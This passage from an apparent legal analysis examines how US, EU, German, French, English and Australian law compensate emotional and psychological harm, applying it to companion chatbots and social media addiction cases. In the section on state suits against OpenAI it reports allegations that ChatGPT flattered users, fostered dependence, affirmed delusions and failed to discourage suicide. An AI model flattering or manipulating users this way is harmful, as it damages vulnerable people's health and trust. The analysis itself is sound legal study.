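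The man in the opening example, who went to the hospital with psychosis, suffered the sort of damage to health that the 1980 letter covers. The woman who depends on her chatbot is a harder case. The FTC would have to persuade a court that months of unhappiness are a substantial injury, although it could count her unhappiness together with other people's, because the letter allows for a small harm to a large number of people. It would also have to answer the argument that she could have closed the app.

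In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. It issued the orders for a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed subpoenaing OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, and that it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

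### Private consumers and lost money

Only the government can sue under the FTC Act. Every state also has its own consumer protection law. Nearly all of these laws let private plaintiffs sue, but many require them to have lost money or property. California voters added this requirement to the state's main unfair competition law in 2004, after some lawyers had used the law to extract settlements from small businesses on behalf of people who had never dealt with those businesses.

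A plaintiff can meet the requirement with a small loss. In 2011 the Supreme Court of California allowed a claim by people who had bought locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the buyers said they would not have bought them if the labels had been accurate. By the same reasoning, the dependent user could claim her subscription fees if the company had lied to her about the app. She could not claim for the friendships she let lapse, and if she used a free version she would probably have no claim at all. Texas, by contrast, lets consumers recover for mental anguish if the seller acted knowingly.

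Public authorities do not have to show that anyone lost money or property. Under New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, for example, a person who has lost money or property can recover the loss or $100, whichever is greater. The state's attorney general can recover up to $5,000 for each willful violation without showing a loss.

### Fixed sums and the need for a concrete injury

Some statutes set a sum, called statutory damages, for each violation. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a company that willfully breaks the rules on credit reports owes the consumer either her actual damages or between $100 and $1,000, and a jury can add punitive damages. Like presumed damages in libel, statutory damages let a plaintiff recover without proving the amount of her loss, but the statute caps them.

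Thomas Robins relied on this statute when he sued Spokeo, a website that compiles profiles of people. Its profile described him as a married, well-off professional in his fifties with children and a graduate degree. Robins said all of this was wrong and that he was out of work. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that a violation of a statute does not by itself entitle a plaintiff to sue in federal court. The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so the plaintiff must also have a "concrete" injury. The Court accepted that an intangible injury can be concrete and told judges to ask whether it closely resembles a harm that American courts have traditionally recognized. It returned the case to the appeals court, which decided that Robins's injury was concrete.

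Five years later the Court applied the test to a large group. TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies, sold businesses an alert that flagged customers whose names matched names on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Its software compared first and last names and ignored birth dates. In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan in Dublin, California, and the salesman turned him away, saying he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name, and he canceled a trip to Mexico. He sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had sent a similar letter about the list between January and July of that year.

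A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, just over $60 million in total. An appeals court cut the punitive damages to $3,936.88 each, which lowered the total to about $40 million. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that only 1,853 class members could sue over the alerts, because TransUnion had sent only their reports to businesses during those seven months. The other 6,332 had the same misleading alert in their files but had not proved that any business saw it. In July 2022 a judge gave preliminary approval to a $9 million settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *TransUnion Reaches $9 Million Deal in Terrorist Watch List Suit* (2022). At the appeals court's rate, the 1,853 would have received about $9.1 million in total.

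Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, thought the 1,853 class members had suffered something close to defamation, because TransUnion had told third parties that they might be terrorists. He compared the others, whose reports TransUnion had not sent to anyone, to people insulted in a letter that the writer left in a desk drawer. They argued that courts presume harm in libel cases. Kavanaugh answered that courts presume harm when it has happened but is hard to measure, whereas these people had faced only a risk. He compared them to a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver, arrives safely, and has no reason to sue.

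Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting with the three liberal justices, thought it was common sense that a letter calling someone a potential drug trafficker is harmful. He had a good point, since TransUnion had mailed such a letter to every member of the class. But the jury heard only about Ramirez's experience, and nobody proved that any other member had opened the envelope. *Standing and Privacy Harms*, a critique of the decision, stresses instead that Congress had explicitly given these people a right to sue.

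Kavanaugh left open whether distress would have been enough. In a footnote he wrote that knowing about a risk may cause emotional harm, which a court might compare to intentional infliction of emotional distress. If judges applied that comparison strictly, a plaintiff with a $1,000 statutory claim might have to show severe distress, which Harris could not do. Some courts have already been strict. In one case, a debt collector's misleading letter had confused and worried a woman, and she won a verdict. The federal appeals court in Chicago threw it out in 2022 because she had not paid anything or otherwise acted on the letter.

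*TransUnion* binds only federal courts, and Thomas noted that people without a concrete injury might still sue in state courts. The results there have varied. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue under a 2008 state law on the collection of fingerprints and other biometric data. An amusement park had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint without the required consent, and she alleged no further harm. In 2022 a California appeals court rejected a job applicant's claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act because he had no concrete injury.

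### California's companion chatbot law

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) on October 13, 2025. New York had passed a law with similar transparency and safety rules earlier that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service or office work, video game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants in speakers.

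Companies that offer companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable user would otherwise be misled. They must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, companies must also report their crisis referrals to the state each year.

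Under the chatbot law, anyone who "suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation" can sue. The plaintiff can seek a court order making the company comply, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Under the money requirement that California voters adopted in 2004, a plaintiff must show both an "injury in fact" and a loss of money or property. The chatbot law requires only an injury in fact, which suggests that a user need not have lost money. Whether distress alone will count is less certain, because the legislature did not define "injury in fact."

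Suppose a 15-year-old has given an app her real age and talks to it for five hours on each of 100 evenings without seeing a reminder. If each evening is a separate violation, which the law does not make clear, she could ask for $100,000. She would still have to prove that she was injured and that the missing reminders caused the injury, and the company would argue that she would have dismissed them and kept talking.

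The two users from the opening example are adults, and neither would have much of a claim. The man believed the program was conscious, but a reasonable user would not have thought it was human. The woman always knew she was talking to a program and was not suicidal.

### New Mexico's cases against Meta

Attorneys general have avoided most of these difficulties by suing over what companies said about safety. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the dangers that Facebook and Instagram posed to children. On March 24, 2026, as PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* describes, a jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had used "unconscionable" practices that took advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience. The second finding was closer to unfairness, because it concerned how Meta treated children as well as what it said.

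The jury counted 37,500 violations on each of two findings and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each violation, for a total of $375 million, according to MLex. The state had asked for roughly $2 billion, a figure Quartz says was based on 208,000 teenagers using the platforms each month. Newsday reported that one juror, Linda Payton, said the jury had compromised on the number of teenagers affected and had chosen the maximum because she thought each child was worth it. The jurors estimated the number of children without having to identify any of them or decide how unhappy Instagram had made each one. The next day, a Los Angeles jury that had to consider one young woman's injuries awarded her $6 million against Meta and YouTube, according to Schulze and Leib (2026), in *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages*.

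In August the New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning a continuing harm to the whole community. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) reports an additional award of $567 million to repair the damage to young people's mental health. It also lists changes that the court will supervise for five years, including time limits for users under 18 and an end to overnight notifications. Mental harm was central to this part of the case, but the court treated it as a public health problem with a cost, so it did not have to decide who was ill or why.

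A second New Mexico case relied even more heavily on Meta's statements. The state accused the company of misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, and another jury found about 43.9 million violations, or more than 20 for every resident of the state. At $5,000 each, the maximum penalty was nearly $219.5 billion. On October 21, 2026, Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. He relied on 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years, some by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and found that Facebook kept repeating its promises after employees had warned that it could not keep them. Meta objected that the state had not shown that a single New Mexican saw, relied on or was harmed by the statements (Hendricks, 2026, *No corporation is too powerful*). Meta has signaled that it will appeal. Its argument that the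 penalty is unconstitutionally excessive seems stronger than its argument about harm, because the attorney general did not have to prove harm to any individual. But the absence of proven harm is a reason to doubt that $25 billion is proportionate.

Most states settled with Meta instead. In August 2026, the company reached an agreement with state attorneys general over teenagers' use of social media. According to Hendricks, Meta paid $459 million that summer to resolve cases from 46 states and two territories, an average of less than $10 million per state or territory.

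### The states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued in their own state courts, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not. The complaints cite the age rating of 12 or 13 that the company gave its app and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states.

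The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. In a claim about false assurances, these incidents are mainly evidence that the product was less safe than OpenAI said. A transcript in which the chatbot agrees with a man's delusion helps the state even if he would have become ill anyway, because the state does not have to prove what caused his illness. The cause would matter only if the man himself sued over the illness.

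Other claims in the suits do not depend on assurances. The states say that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, which is a violation whether or not it upset a child. Iowa has a separate count about the company's testing of autonomous agents. The states also argue that ChatGPT manipulated users and made them dependent through flattery and imitation of human emotion. This allegation fits the woman in the opening example better than any other in the complaints, but it is hard to fit into a claim about false assurances unless OpenAI said something that her dependence contradicts. A company that had promised nothing, or had plainly warned users that its chatbot might be habit-forming, would be much harder to sue for deception.

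Claims based on a company's own assurances also avoid two common defenses. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, does not cover what a company says about its product. The money may not go to the victims, though. New Mexico's constitution, for example, reserves penalties under its consumer law for school construction and other capital projects. A person made ill by a chatbot would have to sue separately and prove their own injury. Four people's separate cases against OpenAI reached a San Francisco court on the same day as the states' suits.

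## Non-material damage in European law, 1833 to 2026

An American who has suffered only distress must find a particular tort or statute that covers it, whereas a French claimant can start from one general rule. The Civil Code of 1804 requires anyone whose fault causes damage of any kind to another person to repair it. French lawyers call injury to feelings, honor or affection moral damage. EU law uses the term non-material damage, which also covers physical pain. In 1833 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, accepted moral damage as a ground for compensation in a suit pharmacists brought over the illegal sale of medicines.

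French judges went on to compensate distress in cases that English and American courts would have dismissed. In 1962 the owner of Lunus, a racehorse electrocuted in a stable, recovered damages for his grief as well as the horse's price. In 1970 the Cour de cassation ruled that a woman could claim over the death of a man she had lived with but not married, 18 years before California's highest court rejected a similar claim. In 2010 the Cour de cassation compensated workers for their permanent anxiety about becoming ill after breathing asbestos, though they were not ill. Michael Buckley, the pipefitter from Grand Central Terminal, had lost in the US Supreme Court on much the same facts.

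The Conseil d'État, which hears claims against the French state, refused to compensate grief until 1961, on the view that tears cannot be turned into money. Since then the main limits have been proof and the size of awards. The claimant must show fault, causation, and damage that is certain and personal to her. Judges, not juries, set the amount, and they can award a symbolic euro for a weak claim. American courts are more wary of allowing distress claims, partly because a jury may then award millions. In France the woman in the opening example, who depends on her chatbot but has no diagnosis, could claim her unhappiness as damage without meeting any threshold. She would still have to prove that the company was at fault and that the chatbot made her unhappy.

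### Germany's closed list

The drafters of the German Civil Code, which took effect in 1900, distrusted payment for injured honor and did not want to give judges the discretion this would require. They allowed money for non-material damage only where a statute provided for it, chiefly for injury to body or health and for loss of liberty. A person humiliated by a newspaper could demand a retraction but not compensation for the humiliation.

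After the Nazi period, Germany's 1949 constitution put human dignity first, and in 1954 the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, recognized a general right of personality. Four years later it awarded 10,000 marks to a brewery owner and amateur show jumper whose photograph a company had used, without asking him, to advertise a sexual tonic. His case closely resembled that of Paolo Pavesich, whose photograph appeared in an insurance advertisement in Georgia without his consent, but the Georgia court, unlike the German one, did not face a statute against such an award.

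In 1961 a German weekly published a freelance writer's made-up interview with Soraya Esfandiary-Bakhtiary, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, about her private life. The civil courts awarded her 15,000 marks, and the publisher complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the judges had overridden the civil code. The court upheld the award in 1973. It reasoned that the code was more than 70 years old, that judges may develop the law where a statute no longer does justice to the constitution's values, and that an invented interview contributes nothing to public debate.

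German courts award money for a violation of personality only if the violation is serious and nothing else, such as a retraction, can make up for it. William Harris, the mocked employee in Maryland, might have done better under this test, because a German court would have weighed how badly his supervisor had degraded him, not how much his nervous condition had worsened. The dependent chatbot user would probably do worse in Germany than in France, because dependence is not on the statutory list and a chatbot that flatters her has not obviously degraded her.

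### A spoiled holiday

The European Union legislates mainly through regulations, which bind people directly, and directives, which require member states to pass laws of their own. When national judges are unsure what an EU law means, they refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg. In 2002, the court had to decide whether the unqualified word "damage" in a directive on package holidays included disappointment.

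Simone Leitner, aged ten, got salmonella poisoning from the food at an all-inclusive club in Turkey, where she was on holiday with her parents. She was ill for the rest of the holiday, which her parents spent nursing her. An Austrian court awarded damages for the illness but nothing for the lost enjoyment, which Austrian law did not cover. In *Leitner v. TUI*, the Court of Justice held that the directive on package travel gave consumers a right to compensation for non-material damage. The judges pointed out that the directive let states allow contract terms limiting compensation for damage other than personal injury, which made sense only if consumers had a right to that compensation. They also thought tour operators in different countries should face the same liability.

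In *Leitner*, the court was interpreting a law on travel and did not create a general European right to compensation for disappointment. A subscriber to a companion app might still look to the case for an analogy, because it concerns a purchase that people make for enjoyment.

### Breach and damage under Article 82

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how organizations may use personal data. Under Article 82, anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" from a breach of the regulation is entitled to compensation. An organization avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

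The leading decision is *UI v Österreichische Post AG*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union issued in May 2023. The Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies from social and demographic data. The service linked one man to a political party without his consent, though it did not share the guess with anyone. According to JD Supra's *Österreichische Post*, he felt offended, upset and exposed, and asked for €1,000.

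The court held that a claimant must prove both the breach and that it caused damage. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, adds that awards under Article 82 are meant only to compensate, so a judge may not increase one to punish the company. But the court rejected any minimum level of seriousness for the damage. JD Supra's *CJEU Rejects Minimum Threshold for GDPR* recounts that German courts had been dismissing minor claims and that the court's adviser, the Advocate General, had recommended a threshold. The judges feared that each country would set a different one.

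The Austrian was in a similar position to the 6,332 people who lost in *TransUnion* because they had not shown that any outsider saw their alerts. The European judges did not require disclosure to an outsider, but the claimant still had to prove his own upset, which almost nobody in the American class had tried to do. It remained unclear how much upset he had to prove, and according to a comment in EU Law Live, the judges could have explained non-material damage much better.

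In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that fear of data misuse can itself be non-material damage if the national court finds the fear well founded. The claimant was one of millions of people whose data hackers had published after breaking into Bulgaria's tax agency in 2019. A month later the Court ruled on a customer of a German electronics store whose staff had handed his purchase documents, including his income and bank details, to a stranger. The staff got the documents back within half an hour. The Court held that if the stranger had not read them, the risk of misuse was purely hypothetical and the customer could not recover damages for fearing it.

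In September 2025 the court confirmed that ordinary negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can qualify as non-material damage. The case concerned a job applicant whose salary negotiations a bank had mistakenly revealed to an acquaintance. He had to prove that he had these feelings and that the breach caused them, but he did not need a diagnosis or have to show that the feelings were severe. This standard is far more generous to claimants than the American rule on severe distress or the English requirement of psychiatric illness.

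### Loss of control, in Germany and England

In 2021 somebody published data on about 533 million Facebook users, some six million of them in Germany. The collectors had run phone numbers in bulk through Facebook's tool for finding friends and recorded which profiles matched. Thousands of Germans sued. On November 18, 2024, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that losing control of one's data, even briefly, is itself non-material damage. A claimant does not have to show that anyone misused the data or that she was afraid. The judges indicated that about €100 would be suitable for loss of control alone.

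Other awards have also been small. In January 2025 the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a man because one of its websites had sent his IP address to Meta in the United States. In an earlier Latvian case, the Court of Justice accepted that an apology can be adequate compensation if it makes up for all of the damage.

Small awards make it affordable to compensate people without a minimum threshold for damage, but they also discourage people from suing individually. At €100 each, Germany's six million affected users would be owed €600 million in total.

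Richard Lloyd, a British consumer campaigner, sought about £3 billion from Google, or £750 for each of the more than four million iPhone users in England and Wales whom he alleged it had secretly tracked in 2011 and 2012. To represent them all without proving what had happened to any one person, he argued that everyone had suffered the same loss of control over their data. In *Lloyd v. Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected the claim. Lord Leggatt read the Data Protection Act 1998 as compensating only financial loss or distress caused by a breach, so a breach alone did not entitle anyone to compensation.

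The Court of Justice distinguishes breach from damage in the same way. The German judges departed from Leggatt by treating loss of control as a consequence of the breach. His view is more coherent, because almost any unlawful disclosure of data involves some loss of control, and if that always counts as damage, a claimant hardly has to prove damage at all. An advantage of the German approach is that millions of people with the same small injury need not each describe their feelings to a judge.

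*Lloyd* concerned an act that Parliament has since replaced. Panopticon's *GDPR compensation claims* noted in 2023 that English judges were often skeptical of minor data claims and that lawyers disagreed about whether a seriousness threshold applied. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal held that no such threshold applied, in a case about police officers whose pension statements had gone to old addresses. The officers' fear of misuse still had to be well founded, as in the Bulgarian case.

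A chatbot user can claim under Article 82 of the GDPR only if the company broke the regulation. If it had no lawful basis for storing the private things she told the chatbot, she could claim for the shame or worry this caused her. Claiming for dependence on the chatbot would be much harder, because she would have to show that the unlawful use of her data, and not just the conversations, caused it.

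### Software as a product

From December 9, 2026, Europeans made ill by a chatbot will be able to seek compensation without proving carelessness or a breach of data rules. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new definition includes software. According to the preamble, this applies whether people install a program or use it through the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive also covers free products supplied by a business, so users of a chatbot's free version are in the same position as subscribers. Companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms of service.

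The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from December 9. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Companies update chatbots so often that few will stay under the old rules for long, although lawyers will argue about which updates are substantial.

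A company's best argument may be that words caused the harm. Under the preamble, information is not a product, so nobody is strictly liable for the contents of an e-book. In 2021 the Court of Justice applied the same idea to an Austrian newspaper whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader injured her ankle by following the advice, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

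A chatbot's reply is only weakly comparable to a newspaper, though both are text, because the software writes a new answer for each user and its maker can design it to remember, flatter and persist. Under another passage in the preamble, which fits chatbots well, a manufacturer remains liable when it designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" and that behavior causes harm.

### Illness, defect and warnings

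The directive compensates death and personal injury, "including medically recognised damage to psychological health", as well as damage to property and private data. According to the preamble, psychological damage is certified by a doctor, affects the victim's general state of health, and may require treatment. The man in the opening example meets this description because a psychiatrist diagnosed him with psychosis. The dependent woman would meet it only if a doctor certified her condition. Invasions of privacy and discrimination do not qualify for compensation by themselves.

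If an injury qualifies, national law decides whether the victim also recovers for non-material losses such as suffering. The man could claim his lost wages in every member state, but his compensation for months of terror would depend on where he lived. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, found that the Dutch bill omitted any express requirement of medical recognition. The omission probably won't help a Dutch claimant without a diagnosis, because the directive forbids states to be more generous than its text unless it expressly lets them. Relatives can claim for their own injuries if national law allows it, which favors families in France.

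A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider its expected use, including predictable misuse by children, the needs of its intended users, and its ability to keep learning. A company that promotes an app to lonely people would therefore have to make it safe for them. A warning does not cure a defect, so a company that warned users that its chatbot may be habit-forming would be much easier to sue under the directive than for deception in an American court.

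The manufacturer also stays responsible as long as it can send updates. It cannot avoid liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect, or that the defect arose because it failed to supply an update needed for safety. It does have a defense if it proves that, while the product was under its control, scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Most of the national bills Freeman and colleagues examined kept this defense, but Finland's did not. Published reports of chatbot users becoming ill weaken the defense each year.

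### Evidence and presumptions

Courts in many European countries have traditionally given claimants little access to their opponents' files. Under the directive, a claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can obtain the company's relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. In a case against a chatbot company, this evidence might include safety tests, complaints from other users and the reasons for an update. The judge can also order the company to present it in an understandable form. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that messages from their in-house lawyers may also have to be disclosed, since many member states do not treat them as privileged.

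The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Three sets of presumptions make this easier, and the company can try to rebut each one.

- The court presumes a defect if the company withholds evidence it had to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage in question, or if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.
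- Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, causation or both, provided the claimant shows that what she asks it to presume is likely.

Mondaq's *Defective by Design* traces the presumptions to *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a case about a man who developed multiple sclerosis soon after a vaccination. The Court of Justice allowed French judges to infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus, but barred them from presuming causation whenever certain facts were present. The directive goes further by making some presumptions compulsory. The hardest dispute will be over which damage is typical of a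 chatbot's defects.

The presumption about broken safety rules could make the EU's AI Act useful to claimants. The act, a 2024 regulation, bans certain manipulative AI systems that cause significant harm, but it gives victims no right to compensation. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that it will prevent harm that builds up over months of conversation, because each message may seem insignificant. He also thinks that labels telling people they are talking to AI do little for users who already know this, and cites evidence that such labels can deepen trust. He interprets the act and does not study how regulators enforce it, but his argument fits the dependent woman's situation.

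### Uneven adoption

The member states had until December 9, 2026, to pass their own laws. Reed Smith found in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other states had drafts. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps, and there was no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The German parliament passed its law on October 8. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects that only the first court decisions will show when a software error leads to compensation. Austria's government had published a draft but had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

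A claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a state misses the deadline for putting a directive into national law, its judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and the claimant may be able to sue the state for the delay.

### The AI Liability Directive

Strict product liability leaves out people with no certified illness. They must rely on national law, which usually requires them to prove fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such claims, and a draft of the Product Liability Directive (Council of the European Union, 2024) still referred to it as a companion law. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

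The proposal would have covered any damage that national law compensates, including purely moral damage in France. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about AI systems in the EU's high-risk category, which probably would not have included most companion apps. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, and that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, the court could have presumed that it did.

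This would have solved only part of a chatbot user's problem. She would not have had to prove that a carelessly designed training process led to a particular reply, which few people outside the company could do. But she would still have had to prove that the replies injured her, because the presumption did not cover that. The Product Liability Directive offers more to the man with psychosis, because its presumptions can cover the link between the product and his illness.

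### Australia's privacy tort

Australian negligence law still requires a recognized psychiatric illness for claims of mental harm, but Parliament made an exception for privacy by amending the Privacy Act to create a new tort. Since June 10, 2025, people in Australia have been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy without proving damage, and judges can award money for distress alone.

The plaintiff must show that the defendant intruded on her seclusion or misused information about her, and that a person in her position would reasonably have expected privacy. The invasion must have been intentional or reckless, so an employee who carelessly sends a file to the wrong address is not liable under the new tort. The invasion must also have been serious, which depends partly on how much offense, distress or harm to dignity it was likely to cause an ordinary person in the plaintiff's position.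 The public interest in protecting her privacy must outweigh competing interests such as freedom of expression. Journalists have an exemption. Damages for non-economic loss and any punitive damages cannot together exceed 478,550 Australian dollars or the limit in defamation cases, whichever is higher.

Article 82, by contrast, has no seriousness test, a presumption that the organization is responsible, and awards of a few hundred euros. If a company's employee deliberately read someone's intimate conversations and passed them around, the victim could recover a substantial sum under the Australian tort without seeing a doctor. Victims of a careless data leak would do better under Article 82.

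## Trials over addictive design, 2022 to 2026

The new European directive treats software as a product and medically recognized psychological damage as an injury. American judges have had to decide both questions case by case, mostly in lawsuits by young people who say social media made them mentally ill. In March 2026, one of these suits led to the first jury verdict on whether an app's design, apart from the content it showed, had harmed a user's mental health.

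Plaintiffs blame design largely because Section 230 shields websites from liability for what other people post. If a girl develops an eating disorder after months of looking at pictures that glorify thinness, she cannot hold the site liable for showing them to her, but she may be able to sue over the features that kept her looking late into the night.

### Separating design from content

California's courts grouped the cases filed there under one judge, Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court. The lead case dates from 2022. Federal courts sent theirs, including suits by states and school districts, to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. The two judges oversee thousands of suits in all. Each judge decides the legal questions that many cases share, then chooses a few cases, called bellwethers, for early trials. The results help lawyers on both sides estimate what the remaining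 cases are worth.

The main California complaint alleges that the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube deliver rewards such as likes unpredictably, because people find unpredictable rewards harder to give up than steady ones. It also challenges endless feeds, badly timed notifications, filters that slim faces and lighten skin, and the ease with which children under 13 can open accounts. It cites Snap's own 2018 research, in which more than a third of users said it was extremely or very important to keep up a "streak", a run of days on which two friends have sent each other pictures.

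In *Social Media Cases*, Kuhl (2023) let two of the complaint's 13 claims go ahead, one for negligence and one accusing Meta of fraudulent concealment. She held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred them. The plaintiffs' claim that the design of the platforms had injured them was critical to her decision, although she noticed that the complaint blamed eating disorders on design in some passages and on users' posts in others.

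Kuhl dismissed the claims for strict product liability. She reasoned that social media platforms are intangible and that people use them too differently for a court to ask what an ordinary consumer expects of one. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* objects that a hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house with it or hangs a picture. The comparison works well for an endless feed, which behaves the same way for everybody, but less well for a recommendation algorithm, whose effect depends on what it has learned about the user.

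Gonzalez Rogers, also in 2023, considered each feature separately. She declined to call whole platforms products but held that particular features could be products if companies distribute them and people use them much like physical goods. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and age checks, but ruled that Section 230 barred claims that endless feeds were a design defect, because a company could fix that defect only by showing less of what its users post. In Los Angeles, plaintiffs could still make the endless feed central to a negligence case.

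Meta tried again to end the leading California case before trial, arguing that the plaintiff's injuries really came from content. The Los Angeles County Superior Court (2025) rejected the argument in November 2025, and Kuhl sent three cases to trial.

### The evidence in K.G.M.'s case

The first plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman from Chico, California, known in court as K.G.M. She said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), though *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (Michigan Public, 2026) gives her age on joining Instagram as 11. She told the jury that as a child she was on social media "all day long", ran to the school bathroom to count the likes on her posts, and withdrew from her friends and family. She said she developed depression and body dysmorphia, an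 obsessive worry about flaws in one's appearance, as she compared herself with other people and altered her pictures with filters. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, as the defendants.

Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, videos that play automatically, notifications and beauty filters. They also showed the jury internal Meta documents. According to one, a company that wanted to win over teenagers "must bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. The documents are strong evidence that Meta wanted young users and knew that some were below its age limit, but weaker evidence that it knew it was making them ill. A negligence claim does not require proof of that knowledge.

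Mark Zuckerberg asked in his testimony why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. One answer is that they are addicted. The woman in the opening example feels miserable on days when she cannot log in to her chatbot, and she logs in again the next day.

The judge told the jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos that K.G.M. saw. This must have been hard, because part of her case was that comparing herself with other people had damaged her view of her own body, and although Instagram supplied the filters, most of the faces she saw came from other users. The instruction would be even harder to follow in a case about a chatbot, because the content is the chatbot's replies, which the company's design produces.

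Meta argued that K.G.M.'s troubles came from her home life. Her medical records indicated that she had experienced emotional and physical abuse there, and the company said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. This is some evidence for Meta, because the therapists had no stake in the lawsuit, but a therapist treating a girl for abuse may not ask how much time she spends on her phone. YouTube argued that it resembled television more than social media. Its data showed that she had watched Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos, for an average of about one minute a day.

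William Harris, the Maryland employee whose supervisor mocked him, lost his award partly because he had been unwell before the mocking began. K.G.M. had a similar difficulty, but the judges in Harris's case asked how much worse he had become, while her jury had to decide whether the apps were a substantial factor in her harm. News reports said she did not have to prove that social media had caused her illness. This makes the test sound looser than it is, because she still had to convince the jury that she would have been better off without the apps.

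### The jury's answers

After deliberating for more than 40 hours, the jurors answered yes to all seven questions on the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta. They found that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram and that its negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. The other five questions concerned warnings. The jurors found that Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realize this. They also found that Meta had not warned users adequately, that a reasonable company would have done so, and that the lack of a warning was also a substantial factor in causing her harm.

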